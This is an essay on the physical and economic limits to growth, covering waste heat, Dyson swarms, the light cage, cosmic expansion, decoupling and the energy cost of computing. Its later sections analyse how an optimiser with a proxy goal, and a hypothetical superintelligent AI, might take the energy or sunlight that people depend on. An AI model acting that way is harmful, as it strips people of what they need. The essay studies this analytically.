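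People could also cool the planet by adding reflective particles to the air or putting sunshades in space. Each watt of sunlight they blocked would make room for a watt of waste heat. If they blocked all sunlight, plants would need artificial light, and the planet could carry about 121,000 terawatts of heat from human activity at today's temperature. Growth of 2.3% a year would reach that limit in about 380 years.

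Balbi and Lingam see three broad paths for a civilisation in this position. It can keep growing and die out, it can slow its growth to about zero or shrink, or it can move some of its activity into space. A civilisation that grows more slowly reaches the same threshold later.

### Moving industry off Earth

The heat limit applies to a planet because its surface area is fixed. Factories in orbit can spread their radiators over a much larger area, and those on lifeless worlds can run hot without harming a biosphere. They can also draw on the sunlight that misses the Earth, which is nearly all of it. The Sun's total output is about 37 billion times the power use at the 6-degree threshold on Earth, enough for roughly another thousand years of growth at 2.3% a year.

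Collecting energy in space would not raise the planetary ceiling on energy use, because power beamed from satellites to cities would become heat on Earth like any other imported energy. A civilisation could keep growing by making things in space and sending down finished goods or information, but it would have to keep its energy use on Earth below that ceiling.

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. The most practical version is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors in orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how people might build one by taking apart Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use the power to mine and launch material for more collectors, which would beam power back for more mining.

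They assume that a third of the collected sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of that goes into lifting material, that half the planet is suitable for collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Under these assumptions, Mercury would be dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. They also assume full automation, since no human workforce could grow so quickly. Machines that build more machines would thus reach the limit set by the Sun's output in decades, while growth at 2.3% a year would take thirteen centuries to reach the same limit.

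Heat still constrains the design. If a complete shell of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun turned all the sunlight into waste heat and radiated it outwards, it would settle at about 394 kelvins, above the boiling point of water. A shell about 1.7 times as far out would be close to 300 kelvins, or 27°C. Engineers could therefore solve the heat problem by building a bigger shell, which would need more material, but no arrangement of collectors can catch more light than the Sun gives off.

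Balbi and Lingam point out that exponential growth can make a planet uninhabitable in about a thousand years, whereas making another planet habitable might take up to 100,000 years with current abilities. A chemical rocket would need about as long to reach a neighbouring star. Faster machines would shorten these times, but a civilisation relying on space to relieve its planet would still have to get there before the heat became dangerous.

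### The speed of light

After using all the light of one star, a growing civilisation needs others. Suppose that it occupies a sphere of radius R around its home, that stars and matter have the same density everywhere, and that it uses everything inside the sphere. Its resources are then proportional to the sphere's volume:

V = (4/3)πR³

If the edge moves outwards at speed v, the volume grows by 4πR²v a year. Dividing by V gives the growth rate:

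r = 3v / R, so v = rR / 3

A fixed growth rate therefore requires an edge that moves faster as the sphere gets bigger. Nothing can travel faster than light, whose speed is c. Setting v equal to c gives the largest sphere at which growth at rate r is still possible:

R = 3c / r

This radius is 100 light years for growth of 3% a year, 130 light years for 2.3% and 300 light years for 1%. The physicist Colin McInnes called this boundary the "light cage" in 2002, and Nachtrieb and Smith call it the Asimov Limit. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes McInnes's example of a population that starts with a sphere the size of the Earth, grows by 1% a year and reaches the cage after about 8,000 years.

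Slower ships make the cage much smaller but have less effect on when the population fills it. At 1% of the speed of light, the radius shrinks from 300 light years to 3, less than the distance to the nearest star, but the population would still take more than 6,600 years to fill it. Slower population growth makes the cage larger. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) finds a limit of about 70 to 100 parsecs (230 to 330 light years) for growth of roughly 0.9 to 1.2% a year. At the slower growth rate that forecasters expect in 2100, the limit is 500 to 1,000 parsecs, still a small part of the galaxy.

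Near the Sun there is about one star for every 250 cubic light years, so a sphere with a radius of 130 light years contains roughly 37,000 stars. Even if all of them were as bright as the Sun, and most are much dimmer, energy use growing at 2.3% a year would require their entire output about 460 years after it reached the Sun's output. The speed of light would therefore end growth at that rate about 1,800 years from now, several centuries before energy use could match the output of the Milky Way.

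As *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) explains, McInnes imagined that a civilisation reaching the light cage must either collapse or agree to limit its growth. The geometry alone implies neither outcome, because the civilisation's edge can keep moving at the speed of light and its resources can keep growing, though no longer exponentially. A population growing by 1% a year would become more and more crowded unless it slowed to match the growth of its resources.

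After t years of expansion at the speed of light from a small start, the radius is ct and the volume is proportional to t³. The growth rate 3v/R becomes

3c / ct = 3 / t

Resources can therefore grow by at most 3% a year after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. Each doubling of the volume takes 26% of the time that has already passed, which is 260 years after the first 1,000 and 260,000 years after the first million. Sandberg (1996) gives the same t³ rule in the mailing-list post *Re: accept no limits*, and adds that physics seems to limit how much information a region of a given size can hold, so nothing inside it could grow exponentially for ever.

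On most scales, growth would be slower than this formula implies. The Milky Way is a disc only about 1,000 light years thick, so an expanding sphere soon reaches its top and bottom. After that, the number of stars inside grows roughly with t², and the growth rate falls to about 2/t. Beyond the galaxy, there is very little matter to collect over long distances. The formula works again only on scales above about 300 million light years, where matter is fairly evenly distributed.

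A civilisation could also get more energy from each region. Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole could turn 5.7% of its mass into light. This would multiply the energy available from stars at least 57-fold, enough for only about 175 years of growth at 2.3% a year.

The total budget still grows at this stage, but all the new resources are at the edge. After 10,000 years of expansion, people near the centre are 10,000 light years from the newest stars, and anything sent back from there would take at least 10,000 years to arrive. The civilisation's growth doesn't make their own star any brighter. Their budget is therefore nearly fixed, and having more of one thing would again mean having less of another.

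### The reachable universe

Expansion at the speed of light cannot continue for ever either, because space itself is expanding. Ord, a philosopher who has written widely on humanity's long-term future, explains why using the standard model of cosmology. Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space, stretches the space between groups at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves the Earth today must cross wider and wider gaps, so it passes galaxies less and less often.

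Ord calculates that such a beam could never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. He calls the region within this distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can in principle observe today. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond the boundary. Telescopes show them as they were billions of years ago, and nobody on Earth will ever see them as they are now.

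All the starlight in the affectable universe comes to about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which Ord proposes as level 4 on Kardashev's scale. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match that output in about 3,300 years. But a civilisation travelling at the speed of light would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies in the affectable universe and 100 billion years to reach 99% of them.

The boundary is also closing in, and each year about three more galaxies pass permanently out of reach. Even a delay of a million years would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by only about 0.02%. Ord concludes that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved what people eventually did in each galaxy by as little as one part in five billion. By this estimate, a civilisation with an incomplete list of goals would lose little by spending a very long time correcting the list before it expanded.

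After about 150 billion years, even the nearest neighbouring galaxy groups will be out of reach of the Local Group, which contains the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies. Its inhabitants will then be unable to gain matter or energy from outside, and their supply will shrink as they use it. New stars may continue to form for between one and 100 trillion years.

Other civilisations might reduce the share further. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, modelled two civilisations expanding towards each other from a great distance. Almost any rival that astronomers could plausibly detect would limit how far humanity could eventually spread.

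### Getting there

These distances are upper limits, and real spacecraft might fall far short of them. Halving the speed halves the reachable distance and cuts the reachable volume to an eighth. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could reach about a thousandth of the matter in the affectable universe.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that reaching other galaxies would take surprisingly few resources for a civilisation that had a Dyson swarm. It would launch small probes directly at every reachable galaxy rather than spreading from star to star. Each probe would carry a 30-gram device that could build copies of itself and larger machines from local material. Launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, so they would need fuel only to slow down on arrival. Depending on the fuel, each probe would weigh between 5 kilograms and 35 tonnes at launch.

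They calculated how far such probes would get if they coasted. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. Ord instead considers craft that stop at galaxies along the way and speed up again, which takes them further.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Fuel for slowing down | Distance when coasting (billion light years) | Distance at constant speed (billion light years) | Bright galaxies within coasting range |
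|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 4.0 | 8.3 | 116 million |
| 80% | Fusion | 7.6 | 13.2 | 762 million |
| 99% | Antimatter | 13.3 | 16.3 | 4.1 billion |

The most energy-intensive of these launches, using fusion rockets, would take six hours of the swarm's power. If the self-copying device weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launch would take 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the journey.

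Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies as their weakest assumptions. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram would destroy a probe. They estimate that about 31 launches per galaxy would be enough for one probe to reach the furthest targets, but the number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as many dangerous grains, each of those galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes.

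Even if the probes arrive, they do not add to the budget at home. Ord calculates that a craft could travel at most 8.2 billion light years and still return or send back a signal. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) shows that if a civilisation spreads at more than 26% of the speed of light, most of its final territory will never be able to send a message to its home galaxy. The civilisation would in practice be many separate economies, each limited to what its own group of galaxies contains.

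### Unknown physics

Predictions of limits have a poor record, and physics is incomplete. Murphy notes that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and John Stuart Mill all expected growth to be temporary because land was limited, and that none of them foresaw the effect of fossil fuels. The limits predicted today may seem just as mistaken in a thousand years.

Murphy replies that one such discovery does not guarantee another, and that no one has identified a new source of energy in the past fifty years. A stronger reply is that even a much higher limit delays the end of exponential growth relatively little. If people could travel at a thousand times the speed of light, the largest sphere in which expansion could sustain 3% growth would have a radius of 100,000 light years instead of 100. It would have a billion times the volume but take only about 700 years longer to fill. Endless growth would require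 either an endless series of such discoveries or one that removed the limits altogether.

The limits also differ in how much they depend on uncertain physics. The waste-heat limit follows from the conservation of energy and the laws of heat radiation, which physicists have tested thoroughly, and a new fuel would not change it. To avoid it on the Earth's surface, people would need to remove heat from the planet by some means other than radiation. The light-speed limit on travel is also very well supported.

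The boundary of the affectable universe is much less certain. It depends on how dark energy will behave over billions of years, which Ord stresses is not settled. The standard model treats its density as constant. If the density falls slowly enough for the expansion to keep accelerating, the reachable region stays finite. If it falls faster and the acceleration ends, a civilisation could in time reach any number of galaxies. If the density rises, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

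Recent measurements give some reason to doubt that dark energy is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope survey in Arizona, maps how the expansion of the universe has changed over time. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, reports a mild mismatch between DESI's second data release and a constant dark energy, but warns that small errors in measuring supernovae can look like a change in dark energy. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) finds that the data favour a recent weakening of dark energy. Under the assumptions of one of its models, dark energy has a 93.8% probability of eventually turning negative. The universe would then stop expanding and begin to contract. The reachable region might no longer have the boundary that Ord describes, but everything in a contracting universe would probably have a limited lifetime.

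Even an endless supply of reachable galaxies would not restore exponential growth. As long as space is expanding, the 3/t rule still holds as an upper limit, because expansion can only slow a traveller's progress from one galaxy to the next. Ord adds that most matter may have decayed by the time anyone reached the more distant galaxies, and that in a large enough universe each civilisation would eventually meet others on every side.

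Two more exotic possibilities might let growth continue. Ord mentions that if people could extract usable energy from dark energy, the supply would grow without limit as space expanded. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* argues that life cannot last for ever in any universe, but allows that strong gravity might alter the shape of space enough to let life or information cross boundaries that now look absolute, perhaps into newly formed baby universes. Nobody knows how to do either, or whether it is possible. These possibilities leave some doubt about whether growth must end, but they don't give planners a reason to expect it to continue for ever.

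## The view that value can keep growing without more energy

Many economists accept that energy use must stop growing but think economic growth doesn't have to stop too. GDP measures value, which depends on design, skill and taste as well as energy. An email does the job of a posted letter with almost no paper or fuel, and playing a good song takes no more energy than playing a dull one. If people kept finding improvements like these, output could keep rising on a fixed energy budget.

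The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2009, "Economics is about value, not matter." He asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not continue for ever in virtual worlds, since a shortage of atoms would not limit people who enjoy vivid virtual goods as much as real ones. Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, argues that even natural resources are a product of knowledge. On this view, the danger to growth would be running out of ideas.

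Noah Smith, an economist who trained as a physicist, replied to Murphy on the blog Noahpinion. Smith accepts Murphy's physics but thinks it refutes a belief that economists do not hold. In their models, "long-term" growth means growth over more than a decade or two, and nobody bases economic decisions on what might happen in 400 years.

### Energy use per unit of GDP

The world uses about 30% less energy per unit of output than in 2000, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026), an improvement of about 1.4% a year. The pace has changed little over several decades. Tracking SDG7's *Energy Efficiency*, part of a report on the United Nations' energy goals, gives 1.2% a year for 1990 to 2010, and the IEA gives 1.3% a year since 2019. The rate varies more between single years and between countries. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) estimated improvements of about 1% for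 the world in 2024, and more than 3% for China and more than 4% for India in 2025.

If energy use stopped growing and intensity kept falling by 1.3% a year, GDP would still grow by 1.3% a year and double in about 54 years. To keep GDP growing at 2025's rate of 3.1%, intensity would have to fall more than twice as fast as it has on average.

National figures can exaggerate decoupling. Murphy cites a study which found that much of Switzerland's apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad. World figures avoid this problem, but Murphy suspects that some recorded growth rests on debt, a claim on future resources that may never exist.

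Unlike the economists, *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) extrapolates the past relationship between energy and GDP. It calculates the GDP at which waste heat would warm the planet by 7 degrees and treats this as an upper limit, though it lists the extrapolation among its main uncertainties. Economists who believe in decoupling expect the relationship between energy and GDP to change, so the calculation is unlikely to persuade them.

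### How much efficiency is left

Murphy's first answer is that machines cannot become more efficient for ever. In *Can Economic Growth Last?*, a 2011 post on the blog Do the Math, Murphy estimates how much room remains for the main uses of energy. Many electric motors already turn about 90% of their energy into useful work. About two-thirds of the energy used in the United States passes through heat engines, such as car engines and coal plants, whose greatest possible efficiency is

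1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the temperatures are in kelvins. An engine running at 1,500 kelvins in surroundings at 300 could be at most 80% efficient. Real power plants manage 30 to 40%, and engineering problems make even a doubling unlikely. Refrigerators and LED lamps are within about a factor of three of their limits.

Large gains in small sectors do not change the total much. If people used 10% of their energy for direct heating and replaced every boiler with a perfect heat pump, that share might fall to 1%, but total energy use would fall by only 9%. Murphy expects overall efficiency to improve about twofold before it reaches physical and practical limits. At 1% a year, a twofold improvement would take 70 years and a fourfold improvement would take 140.

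These limits apply to particular tasks. Heating a litre of water by one degree will always take 4,184 joules, but replacing a flight with a video call can save energy even if engines don't improve. Murphy agrees that such substitutions will continue. But people will still need to eat, keep warm and move goods, so nearly all further growth would eventually have to come from activities that use hardly any energy.

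### Can energy become a tiny share of the economy?

Murphy thinks value could not keep growing for long without more energy. Suppose half the economy depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing, and GDP keeps growing tenfold each century. The physical half would shrink to 5% of the economy after one century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would become almost free compared with people's incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, because one person could then afford to buy them all and raise the price. Since everyone needs these goods, their price would settle above zero, and growth in the rest of the economy would stop. If the physical share could not fall below a quarter, for example, the economy would only double after physical growth ended.

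Smith replies that air is also vital and limited, yet it is free and nobody tries to buy it all. Smith adds that attempts to corner a market nearly always fail because the buying drives up the price until the buyer has to give up. This is sound, since a buyer cannot get the whole supply at today's price. The comparison with air is weaker. Air is free because there is more of it than anyone wants to breathe, but at an energy ceiling people would be using all the energy available and competing for more, so Murphy is probably right that energy would keep a significant price.

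It does not follow that growth would stop. The economist Robin Hanson shows this in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, using a standard formula called Cobb–Douglas:

U = E^a × N^(1−a)

Here U is people's welfare, E is energy, N is everything else, and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, people spend the fraction a of their income on energy, however large N becomes. If a is 0.1, energy always takes 10% of income, which meets Murphy's requirement that energy's share not fall below some minimum. Yet if E stays constant and N grows tenfold, welfare grows about eightfold, and it can keep growing without limit as N grows. The price of energy in terms of other goods also rises tenfold, so energy does not become cheap.

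Hanson's formula assumes that enough of everything else can make up for any shortage of energy. Economists also use formulas in which goods replace each other less easily. One example is

U = 1 / (0.1/E + 0.9/N)

If E and N both start at 1, welfare is 1 and energy again takes 10% of income. When N has grown to 9, welfare is 5 and energy takes half of income. When N reaches 81, welfare is 9 and energy takes 90%. Welfare can never exceed 10, however large N becomes. Growth ends in this case, but with energy taking nearly all spending, the reverse of the cheap energy that Murphy objected to. Whether a fixed energy supply stops growth therefore depends on how well other things can replace energy in people's lives, which can't be determined from thermodynamics alone.

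Murphy and Smith also disagree about virtual reality. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy recounts a dinner conversation with an economist who suggested that people could one day enjoy virtual mansions and weekends in Paris using very little energy. Murphy replied that a supercomputer at the University of California San Diego used about 50,000 times as much power as a human body, and that some people would always prefer real flowers to virtual ones. Smith points out that even if 100 people stayed outside the virtual world and never got richer, the economy would still grow as long as everyone inside kept getting richer.

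By the end of the exchange, Murphy and Smith disagree less than their tone suggests. Murphy concedes that people with fixed energy and fixed GDP could keep improving their quality of life, perhaps for thousands of years, but doubts that it could improve tenfold each century. Smith takes this as conceding the whole argument, because economists would count such improvements as growth. But Smith also expects growth to end once people have everything they want, perhaps by using technology to change their desires.

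### Value per atom

Even if better designs could replace energy, there might be a limit to how much value people could get from a given amount of matter. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that an economy growing by 2% a year would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times larger in 8,200 years. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. If people could use only a thousandth of the atoms, growth would reach the same point just 350 years earlier.

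Hanson had made a similar calculation in 2009, in *Limits To Growth*. World output was then doubling about every fifteen years, and 10,000 years at that rate would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰. If that output were spread over 10⁷⁰ atoms, each atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, one person living 10¹⁴⁰ times better, or some mixture of the two. Hanson thinks it physically impossible to fit so many worthwhile lives into an atom, which leaves the question of whether one life could become that much better.

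Caplan thinks value could keep growing without more energy. In a second Econlib post, he imagines a universe with one inhabitant and an excellent virtual reality machine, in which whatever the inhabitant thinks of happens. He asks why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours if they find virtual reality a good substitute for reality.

Hanson answers with a hypothetical gamble. A very poor person with ordinary caution about risk (the value they place on income rises with its square root) can either live twenty times better for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and live 10¹⁴⁰ times better only if every die shows a one. If a life 10¹⁴⁰ times better were really worth that much, they should choose the dice. Hanson doubts that any experience could be enjoyable enough to make a human want this gamble.

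In *Limits of Imagination*, Hanson applies the same test to virtual worlds that improve by 4% a year. After 529 years they would be a billion times better. Someone whose welfare was years of life multiplied by quality would be indifferent between 310 years in today's virtual world and ten seconds in the later one. Yet most people do not get billions of times more from the best stories than from fairly good ones. A reader objected that this is an argument from incredulity, and suggested that mathematics might never run out, since a few atoms of ink can record an astonishing theorem. Even with an endless supply of discoveries, each would still have to be worth more than the last by a steady percentage.

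Karnofsky considers similar objections in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. A single new experience could in principle provide the growth without more energy if people valued it at 10⁸⁵ of today's dollars. But that is about 10⁷¹ times the world's yearly output, and a risk-neutral person would accept almost certain death for a one in 10⁷¹ chance of having the experience.

Karnofsky then assumes, very generously, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year. Growth of 2% a year would reach even this level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold.) After another 1,200 years of growth at that rate, each atom's year would have to be worth about 20 billion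 perfect years.

Karnofsky stresses that this argument does not prove such growth impossible. It also assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people really value. Statisticians measure growth by comparing one year's goods with the previous year's, so recorded GDP could conceivably rise for thousands of years without anyone being willing to take Hanson's gamble. That would allow endless growth in recorded GDP, but would not show that people's lives can keep improving endlessly.

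Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, reach a similar conclusion about growth. They imagine people instantly turning the whole mass of the Milky Way into human beings, each producing as much as today's world economy. Over 100,000 years, this would be an average return of only about 0.1% a year on everything humanity could invest today. If each person instead produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would be about 0.3%.

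They also argue that value is finite. A region of limited size and mass can store only a limited amount of information, so the matter people can reach has a finite number of distinguishable arrangements. If value depends on how the world is arranged, including the brains that do the valuing, some arrangement must have the highest possible value. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) notes more generally that no directly measurable quantity could grow without limit if the reachable part of the universe had only finitely many possible states.

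An anonymous comment on Overcoming Bias correctly points out that limiting the number of states does not limit how much value someone places on any one of them. So a finite number of states guarantees that value has a maximum, but does not determine how large it is. Hanson's and Karnofsky's gambles are the best available evidence about its size. They make it unlikely that creatures like us could enjoy many thousands of years of 2% growth, though beings with very different minds might.

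### The energy cost of computing

A virtual economy would run on computers, and physics sets a clearer limit for these. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. The Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit at temperature T, is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to roughly 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

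*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses this to estimate how much more energy-efficient computer chips could become. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits. The paper assumes ten erasures per operation, to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so the gap is a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

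If a virtual economy had a fixed supply of energy and its value rose in proportion to the amount of computing it did, this gap would allow growth of 2% a year for about 750 years (ln(3,000,000) / ln(1.02)). If each operation needed 100 erasures instead of ten, growth would end only about 115 years sooner.

Value need not rise in proportion to computing, because better software can get more out of each operation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve the effective computing power of AI by about 13 orders of magnitude. They reason that a future model trained with 10²⁹ operations would use about 100,000 times as many as a person does in a lifetime of learning, which suggests that matching the brain's efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. Better data and better learning methods might add another four to twelve. They describe the work as a rough research note,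 and the software estimate is its most speculative part.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Years of growth at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips of the current kind | 200 times | 270 |
| Chips at the Landauer limit | 3 million times | 750 |
| Better software | 10 trillion times | 1,500 |
| More energy for AI chips, from sunlight on Earth | 300,000 times | 640 |
| A further increase, from the Sun's whole output | 1 billion times | 1,050 |

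The second row includes the first. The fourth assumes that AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold and that energy supply grows 3,000-fold. The 3,000-fold figure looks generous, because solar panels on all the world's land would supply only about 340 times present energy use. With energy fixed, better chips and software together would allow about 2,250 years of growth at 2% a year, if Davidson and colleagues are right about software and if value grows as fast as effective computing.

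The world uses roughly six million joules of energy for each dollar of output. If decoupling let output grow by 2% a year with energy use fixed, then after about 3,200 years, producing a dollar's worth of value at today's prices would have to take less energy than the minimum needed to erase one bit of information at room temperature.

Other estimates are based on the physics of matter instead of the energy needed to erase information. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated how fast an "ultimate laptop", a kilogram of matter computing at the physical limit, could run. Computing power that doubled every two years would reach that level in about 250 years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimated that such doubling could continue for at most 600 years in any civilisation, even one expanding at the speed of light.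 At 2% growth a year, computing power would take about 4,650 years to increase by the forty orders of magnitude in Lloyd's estimate.

### Reversible computers and a colder universe

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that destroy information. An ordinary AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Someone who sees a 0 cannot tell which of three pairs of inputs produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so the limit does not apply to it. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any computation this way. It would record its intermediate steps, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear the record without destroying information.

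Davidson and colleagues therefore note that reversible computers might exceed their estimate of 6.5 orders of magnitude. If someone could build these computers at scale, the 750-year figure would no longer be a firm limit. The computers would still need memory for the extra records, energy to correct errors, and more time, because circuits usually have to run more slowly to waste less energy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) lists Bremermann's limit, a bound on how fast a given mass can compute, among the constraints that would apply even to reversible machines. It concludes that all such limits are too distant to prevent AI-driven growth this century.

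Another way to get more from each joule is to wait. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that an advanced civilisation might save its resources and sleep until the distant future. The background radiation is now at 2.7 kelvins. By their estimate, it will eventually be so cold that the same energy budget could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. They offer this as a possible reason why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations.

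Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting. The proposal assumes that a computer can get rid of the disorder it creates only by passing it to the background radiation as heat. But the universe today contains vast amounts of matter that has not reached its maximum disorder. A computer could transfer its unwanted bits to this matter now, at any temperature, using up one bit of the matter's remaining order for each bit it erased.

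If the reply is right, a civilisation can preserve its budget by waiting but cannot enlarge it. The number of bits it can erase depends on how much order is left in the matter it controls, and that order is a stock, like a seam of coal.

### Which attributes can keep growing

Whether the feasible set has a limit matters more for omitted attributes than whether GDP can grow forever. A society could have unlimited growth in one attribute and a fixed supply of another.

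Suppose a society has ten units of energy a year and uses six for virtual entertainment and four for heating homes. Its proxy objective counts only entertainment. If better software doubles the entertainment from each unit of energy, the proxy rises from 6 to 12 without any cut to heating. This decoupling removes the energy limit on the proxy, but heating is still limited by the energy it receives. Moving a unit of energy from heating to entertainment now adds two units of entertainment instead of one. However good the software becomes, an optimiser that maximises the proxy still does best by giving heating as little energy as possible, and each improvement increases the gain from doing so.

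Markets can have a similar effect even without a single optimiser. In Hanson's example, other goods grow tenfold while energy stays fixed, so energy becomes ten times more expensive in terms of those goods. Someone whose income did not grow could then afford only a tenth as much energy, even though average welfare might be rising. Smith's holdouts could keep the same standard of living while the virtual economy grew around them only if something protected their access to energy.

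Moving everyone into virtual worlds would not avoid the problem. A reader of Caplan's first Econlib post observed that people with a finite amount of computing would have to choose between running more minds and giving existing minds a richer world. They would also want to think faster and remember more, which would take computing from other uses.

The attributes most likely to hit a ceiling are those that need a scarce resource for every unit. Wildlife, quiet and open country need land. Food, warmth and travel need energy. Leisure, friendship and looking after a sick parent need time, and a richer person still has only 24 hours in a day. A digital mind might fit more experience into those hours, but running it faster would use more energy.

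One person's use of knowledge leaves just as much for everyone else, and the same is true of a melody, a recipe or a fairer voting rule. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources. That assumption barely holds for an idea people already have, so an optimiser would gain little by suppressing it.

Some things people value use few resources but still cannot increase for everyone, even with better technology. A reader of Smith's post argued that status is the most valuable thing people have, and that one person can gain it only if another loses it.

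Most real attributes combine a part that needs almost no energy with a part that needs physical resources. Knowing how to treat a rare disease takes almost no energy, but using that knowledge takes a doctor's time, a heated clinic and a supply of drugs. An optimiser whose goal omitted health would have no reason to destroy the knowledge, but it could still take away what patients need to benefit from it.

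## The view that abundance makes the trade-off harmless

People who accept both the degradation result and the physical ceilings can still doubt that anyone would lose much. If the economy stops growing only when it is billions of times larger than today's, everything patients need, such as heated clinics and drugs, would take a tiny share of it, and even an optimiser with other goals might let them have that share.

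### Wants that a finite amount can satisfy

A preference is satiable if some finite amount of resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully, as with the desire to have enough to eat. It is unsatiable if more resources would always satisfy it substantially better, as with the desire for as many happy people as possible to exist.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a future in which superintelligent AI, or AI far more capable than people, has made the world enormously rich. For 5% of world output to pay 7.6 billion people $40,000 each a year, or about $300 trillion in total, annual output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is about six doublings from the 2017 level, or 50 to 75 times as much, depending on how one adjusts for price differences between countries. If growth continued at 2025's rate of 3.1%, six doublings would take about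 135 years. The world could therefore afford this income long before energy use reached the sunlight ceiling, even without AI.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that in such a rich world, whether people are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. They describe a planner who cares mainly about consumers who want meat and slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner might allow factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the country gets richer, the saving matters less, and eventually the planner discourages the practice. With enough wealth, this happens as long as the planner cares about animals "at least a tiny little bit", but it never happens if the planner doesn't care about them at all.

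They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for very small numbers. It would satisfy many people while taking almost nothing from anyone else, and it would be a sensible precaution for rulers who are unsure which values are right. But they apply it only to values that face little opposition apart from objections to the resources they use. If a powerful group wants to suppress a religion out of hatred, more wealth will not make the group tolerant.

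Even if each person's wants can be satisfied, total demand grows without limit if the population does. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly. If paying each claimant $40,000 takes 5% of output, doubling the population while output stays the same raises that share to 10%, and the payments would take all output in fewer than five doublings.

### What sparing the Earth would cost

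Much of the debate about AI and abundance concerns sunlight. Suppose that an AI surrounds the Sun with collectors and has to decide whether to leave a gap for the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, and at its distance d the Sun's light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Its share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

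One way to see how little this is would be to express it as lost time. An economy that grows at rate r and gives up a share f of its income reaches each later level of income about f / r years late. At 1% growth a year, giving up the Earth's share of sunlight costs 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ years, or 1.4 seconds. At 2.3% it costs about 0.6 seconds. (Once growth has ended, the economy can no longer catch up, and it stays poorer by one part in 2.2 billion.)

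People could live on much less than all the light that now reaches the Earth:

| What people keep | Power (terawatts) | Share of the Sun's output | Delay at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 seconds |
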